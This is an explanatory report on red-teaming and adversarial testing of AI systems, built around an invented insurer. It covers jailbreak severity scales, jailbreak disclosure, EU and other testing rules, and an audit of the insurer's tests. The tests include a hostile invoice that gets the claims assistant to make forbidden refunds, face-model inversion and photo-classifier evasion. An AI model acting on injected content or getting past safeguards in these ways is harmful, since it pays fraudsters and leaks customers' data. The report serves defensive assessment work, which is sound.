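| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
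| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if there is no quick repair or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. This prevents a company from explaining away an awkward result, though the company can still score the axes leniently. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

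Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In the example, a jailbroken model finds it that month, when no other tool can, so the capability gain is high. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. Assessors could still raise the level, because an unknown critical flaw in widely used software may justify an urgent response on its own.

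If a present-day model found Log4Shell after the same kind of jailbreak, the finding would be rated CJS-0, even though the model had done the same thing. The scale measures the capability a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, and every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain would be zero.

A rating therefore needs a date, because it may fall if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, or rise if someone posts the technique online. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would probably score zero or close to it. But the scale might not have settled the argument in June, because it rates what a jailbreak has unlocked, while the government seems to have been worried about what the model could do.

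### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's article supports a similar scale for jailbreaks but warns against using it alone to decide what to repair. CVSS doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The article cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. A later system, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, can achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision procedure that accounts for more of the context.

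The same criticism applies to the four axes, which don't include what the jailbroken model can access. One technique could be harmless on a customer service chatbot and disastrous on an agent that controls a company's servers. The refund attack on the insurer, for example, gives the attacker no new capability, only access to the insurer's money, and Anthropic lists fraud as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. The insurer therefore needs its own rating based on losses.

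Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer the scale to be run by a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its author has an interest in that outcome as a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, but the objection is reasonable.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Moving the work to the forum makes it less dependent on one company, but the forum's members still build the models.

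Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme, scores each technique from 0 to 10, based partly on how many models and vendors it affects, whereas Anthropic's breadth axis counts targets and types of attack. A report that calls a jailbreak "severe" should name the scale, the version and the date.

### Telling the company that can fix it

The insurer can repair its refund tool, but has to report flaws in the model or its filter to the hosting company. Outside researchers also depend on such reports, and in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the reporting system doesn't work. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers.

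They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies run bug bounties that researchers must be accepted into. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements that can stop them from discussing a flaw even after the company has fixed it. The agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Each company judges severity by its own unpublished criteria, even though admitting a serious jailbreak would damage its reputation.

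Other companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs people to report jailbreaks through buttons inside its products, but these don't let them describe the technique. It argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

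That reply may be too optimistic, given how often adapted attacks have beaten published defences. But even if a full repair takes years, the company benefits from knowing about the jailbreak because it can watch for people using it. Non-disclosure agreements also have a legitimate purpose, since publishing a jailbreak before the repair would help attackers. Conventional security handles that risk with an embargo of a few months, after which the researcher may publish.

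After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a channel closer to that approach. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains why cyber reports get better treatment than reports about weapons.

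Response times are mostly up to the developer. Anthropic has proposed to start temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company at once and publish how long repairs take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the centre, though developers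 can still choose not to respond.

Such a clearinghouse might have helped in June, when Amazon's report went to the White House while the severity of its findings was still in dispute. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. The report might have reached officials anyway, but they would have had an independent severity rating alongside it.

The insurer can set better terms for its own systems. It publishes an address for reports, replies within one working day and aims to repair serious flaws within ten working days. Researchers may publish after 90 days, or earlier if the repair is ready. The insurer's contract with the hosting company should allow it to report flaws in the model and to tell customers if their data has leaked. Otherwise a non-disclosure agreement could prevent it from warning them.

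## What laws and standards require, and how to judge a testing programme

The insurer chose most of its own test intervals and repair deadlines because the law sets few of them. As of December 2026, several laws require companies to protect AI systems against attack, but they rarely describe a test precisely enough to determine whether a company has failed it. Zhou found the same gap in guidance for regulated software, which describes what a company must demonstrate but not how its engineers should test.

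The insurer keeps its accounts in pounds. Suppose it also sells policies through an Irish subsidiary, which uses the same three systems and must follow EU law.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 15(5), which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to the attacks listed in the article.

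That list names evasion explicitly. Model inversion belongs under "confidentiality attacks", and a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble (available from the Future of Life Institute) gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. The list doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. A garage that gets an assistant to pay it a refund has clearly altered the system's outputs, so the general duty should cover that. A customer who talks the assistant into a false burglary story is a harder case, because someone with a login is arguably not an unauthorised third party.

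*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes failures that an attacker causes from those that follow natural changes in the data, such as grainier photos.

Article 9 of the Act (unofficial copy in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. This is close to the insurer's practice of writing success rules first. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds, and the law firm Lewis Silkin complains in *AI contracts* that it does little to explain the attacks or indicate what might be "appropriate".

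Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

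The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's security requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A buyer who receives paperwork showing this should still ask whether anyone ran an evasion test.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a high-risk system after it is sold, throughout its life, under a written plan. It sets no interval for this monitoring. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plan. A provider that only counts complaints will miss any attack that its victims don't notice.

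None of the insurer's systems appears to be high-risk. The Act's list covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for life and health cover. It leaves out face matching that only confirms people are who they claim to be, and its credit-scoring category exempts fraud detection. A model built to price health policies would be high-risk.

### A ban that depends on resistance to jailbreaks

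One binding rule that depends on jailbreaks took effect on 2 December 2026. The July amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even without intending such output, a developer breaks the ban if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

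According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways to get around them. A developer that had never attacked its own image generator would find this hard to demonstrate. The rule sets no test interval, but the developer must correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including jailbreaks.

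Under the amendment, red teams may check a system's compliance with the ban on child abuse material only where national law gives them a defence. The insurer's assistant produces only text, so the ban on images barely applies to it, and its rule against trying to produce such material should stay.

### Adversarial testing of the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing outright, but only from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the related code of practice expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement published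 by the Future of Life Institute.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcing it only a year later, and that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The company that hosts the insurer's language model may well be subject to the duty, but the insurer is not.

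Article 55 sets no interval, so developers look to the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories evaluate their models throughout the life cycle and keep assessing whether their safeguards work. According to a law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt it. They also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

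The Code is more specific about the quality of testing. It requires testers to match the abilities of likely attackers, for instance in computing power, tools and fine-tuning, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. These evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's gradients and a version with the fewest safeguards.

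A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing doesn't prove compliance either, because codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, according to the July amendment. The Code covers models, not the products that other companies build on them, so the hosting company could follow all of it without anyone testing whether the insurer's assistant pays false refunds.

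### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more to the insurer, because the insurer trained its face model on customers' photographs. Article 32 requires a company to test its security measures "regularly" but sets no interval.

Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, makes it difficult for a company to argue that its trained model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, on the grounds that the weights are only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use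 to get the data.

The opinion lists model inversion, membership inference and the repetition of training data among the attacks that tests might cover. It also directs regulators to consider how often and how well the company has tested. A company that can't document its claim may be in breach of the GDPR's accountability rules, even if no attack has succeeded.

The insurer's face model would fail because judges recognised volunteers in the reconstructed faces, and hiding the match scores reduced the leak but did not clearly end it. The insurer should therefore treat the weights as customers' personal data, which affects who may hold a copy and when to delete it.

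### Financial rules and the three-year test

Insurance companies must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* confirms, although the Act exempts the smallest. The text published by the Council of the EU requires insurers to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers may be employees but must be independent. The company must then fix every weakness they find and check that the fix worked, which in effect requires a retest.

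Paying claims is almost certainly a critical function for an insurer, so the yearly test should include the photo classifier. DORA's list of suitable tests includes vulnerability scans, code reviews and penetration tests, but no tests specific to AI. An insurer could therefore probably satisfy the list without testing its classifier on altered photos.

Larger firms also need a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though a regulator can ask for one more or less often. For this test, specialists study who is likely to attack the firm, and testers then imitate those attackers on its live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. The attack phase should last at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders must not know about it. If the testers get stuck, the few managers who know about the test can give them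 the information or access they need to try the next step.

An insurer normally has to do this only if its yearly premiums exceed €1.5 billion, its reserves for future claims exceed €10 billion, and it also passes a higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums. If the invented insurer's 12,000 customers each paid €1,000 a year, its premiums would come to €12 million.

For firms that do qualify, the scope covers all the technology behind the chosen functions, including outsourced services, so it can include a hosted language model. The supplier must take part, and several firms that share a supplier can test it together. But the procedure describes attacks on servers, networks and staff. It covers AI components as software and doesn't require evasion, inversion or jailbreak tests, so testers who get in with a stolen password may never attack a model's behaviour.

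Afterwards, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation doesn't certify that the firm is secure, and a customer who sees it should ask which functions the test covered.

### Voluntary standards and the American arrangement

The United States has mostly relied on voluntary guidance, which *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts with the EU's binding duties. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 recommends testing AI systems before deployment and "regularly while in operation". In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for AI, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including language-model assistants and predictive models. The catalogue includes a control for penetration testing, but each organisation sets its own interval between tests.

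In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body, which issued its baseline specification that April. Both documents require developers to test a system's security before release and again after a major update, which they treat as a new version. This is the clearest trigger for retesting in any of these texts, although the insurer still has to decide what counts as "major". Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) notes that the British code comes with worked examples. Two of them, a customer chatbot on a hosted language model and a fraud detector built from an open model, closely resemble the insurer's own systems.

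A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the government showed that it could still take a model off the market when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 that month. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. The hosting company may therefore be able to tell the insurer that officials tested its model, but the insurer can't find out from public sources what they tried.

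The texts compare as follows.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Attacks covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Evasion and confidentiality attacks | Before sale, then whatever is "appropriate" |
| AI Act, ban on sexual images | Binding | Foreseeable ways round safeguards | When someone observes or reports misuse |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on a few developers | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | No interval |
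| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The same | Framework every 12 months, model reports every six |
| GDPR and Opinion 28/2024 | GDPR binding, opinion guides regulators | Inversion, membership inference, repeated training data | "Regularly" |
| DORA, general testing | Binding | None specific to AI | Every year |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Binding on large firms | None specific to AI | Every three years |
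| NIST framework | Voluntary | Security in general | Before deployment, then "regularly" |
| British code and ETSI baseline | Voluntary | Security, including attacks specific to AI | Before release and after a major update |
| US access before release | Voluntary on paper | Unpublished | Up to 30 days before release |

The only test the insurer must run at a fixed interval is the yearly one DORA requires, and that test needn't include evasion, model inversion or jailbreaks. Anyone who wants to know whether the insurer has tested its models properly has to look at its records.

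### The charge of security theatre

Some critics doubt that such testing means much even when it happens. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used public reports to study six red-teaming exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacking conference DEF CON. They concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

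The six exercises had little in common except the name. Some teams looked for a specific danger and others for anything "harmful". Two ran for six or seven months, while crowdsourced testers got 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers with little time kept attacking the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there, which left harder areas untested.

Only half the exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one led to publication of the full set of attacks, which numbered 38,961. No exercise's full cost was disclosed. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside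 team may recommend it but can't enforce it.

They don't dismiss the practice. In every case the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their sample was small and depended on what companies chose to publish, so the developers may have done more in private.

Practice since then has answered part of the criticism. FAR.AI published how many attacks it tried on each model, what they cost and how often its judge was wrong. Google DeepMind reported that new attacks still beat its improved Gemini model, a result it would not have published if it wanted only to reassure people. Outside testers now have more access through the Code of Practice and arrangements such as OpenAI's embedded assessments.

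Reports on repairs still often lack detail, including those on Fable 5's new classifier and on the continuous attacks that OpenAI and Google run against their own agents. There is also little public evidence that a company's own red team can stop a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of what the model could do, not because its safeguards had failed a test, and it withdrew Fable 5 on the government's orders.

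### Records to ask for

Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions to ask before, during and after a test. An assessor can turn most of these questions into requests for seven records.

| Record | What it should contain | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Components and versions, attackers, attack classes, and reasons for each omission | A missing test may pass for a clean result |
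| Access | Logins, query limits, weights or no weights, safeguards on or off | The testers may have had less than a real attacker |
| Attempts | Tries per goal, people, hours, money and the stopping rule | "No successful attack" may mean that someone tried twice |
| Judge | The success rule, its date, and the judge's error rates | Someone may have decided afterwards what counted |
| Raw results | Every attempt, including failures, with the system's logs | Nobody can recalculate the success rate, and the examples may be hand-picked |
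| Fixes | The cause, the change, its owner and the date | The work may have ended with the report |
| Retests | New variants, harmless requests, and a tester who hadn't seen the fix | The fix may block only one wording |

Checking that these documents exist isn't enough. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the company has completed and recorded its robustness tests. The insurer could have answered yes after running AutoAttack, before the adaptive attack showed how weak its photo classifier was.

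An assessor learns more by following one finding from the raw log to the retest. She might pick a refund the assistant shouldn't have paid, find it in the payment log, read the change an engineer made in response, and rerun one of the new variants of the attack herself. She should then pick a test that found no failures and work out what the testers could have missed, given their access and number of tries. She should also check that the rule for what counts as a successful attack was written before the first attempt.

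Suppliers have a fair reason not to hand over working jailbreaks or reconstructed faces, but they can let the assessor view them on their premises. If a supplier will show her only one record, she should choose a retest, because a retest happens only after a flaw has been found and repaired. She should be more suspicious of a file in which every attack failed than of one in which several succeeded, because attackers who adapted their methods have broken many published defences.

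She should also ask which result would have stopped the release, and who had the authority to stop it. If nobody can answer, the test may still have found flaws worth knowing about, but it had little chance of changing the decision to release.

### A verdict on the insurer

The insurer does well on the first five records. Its scope has a column for omissions, its insider tests used the model's weights, and it counted attempts and kept records of the failures. It relied on payment logs where it could. Where it needed human judges, they didn't know which photos were doctored or whose face they were looking at. An assessor can find the gaps by comparing the scope with the results row by row.

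| Test in the scope | Result on file | Repair and retest on file |
|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier, fraudster | A photographed screen worked for 6 of 10 further pictures | None |
| Photo classifier, insider | 88% of doctored photos succeeded | None |
| Face model, masks and pictures | None | None |
| Face model, inversion | 19 of 50 people recognised | Scores hidden, then 9 of 50 recognised |
| Assistant, false account of a loss | None | None |
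| Assistant, forbidden refund | 9 of 60 conversations by hand, 21 of 300 by program | New check in the tool, then 0 of 40 new variants |
| Assistant, hostile invoice | 27 of 200 conversations | The same check, but no retest with invoices |

Two of the seven tests have no result. The team planned to try masks and printed pictures on the face model and to ask the assistant for false burglary stories, but the file doesn't show that it did either. The photographed-screen attack, which the team ranked first for repair, is still open. The engineers considered several repairs but recorded no decision.

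The missing invoice retest is the easiest gap to overlook, because the repaired tool blocked every new variant of the other refund attack. The repair checks whether a payment is due, but not whose bank account will receive it. If a customer who is owed £40 uploads a garage's hostile invoice, the assistant could still send the £40 to the garage. The original invoice tests wouldn't reveal this unless the test customers were owed refunds, so the team has to write new tests.

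The assessor should accept that the insurer tested seriously and that its fix for the forbidden refunds works, but she shouldn't approve the programme as a whole. The insurer still needs to run the two missing tests, repeat the invoice attack with customers who are owed money, and choose a fix for photographed screens. Each task needs a named owner and a deadline before the next yearly test. Until then, the insurer should switch off refunds in any conversation where the assistant has read an invoice, and have an investigator inspect the car before it pays a large claim.
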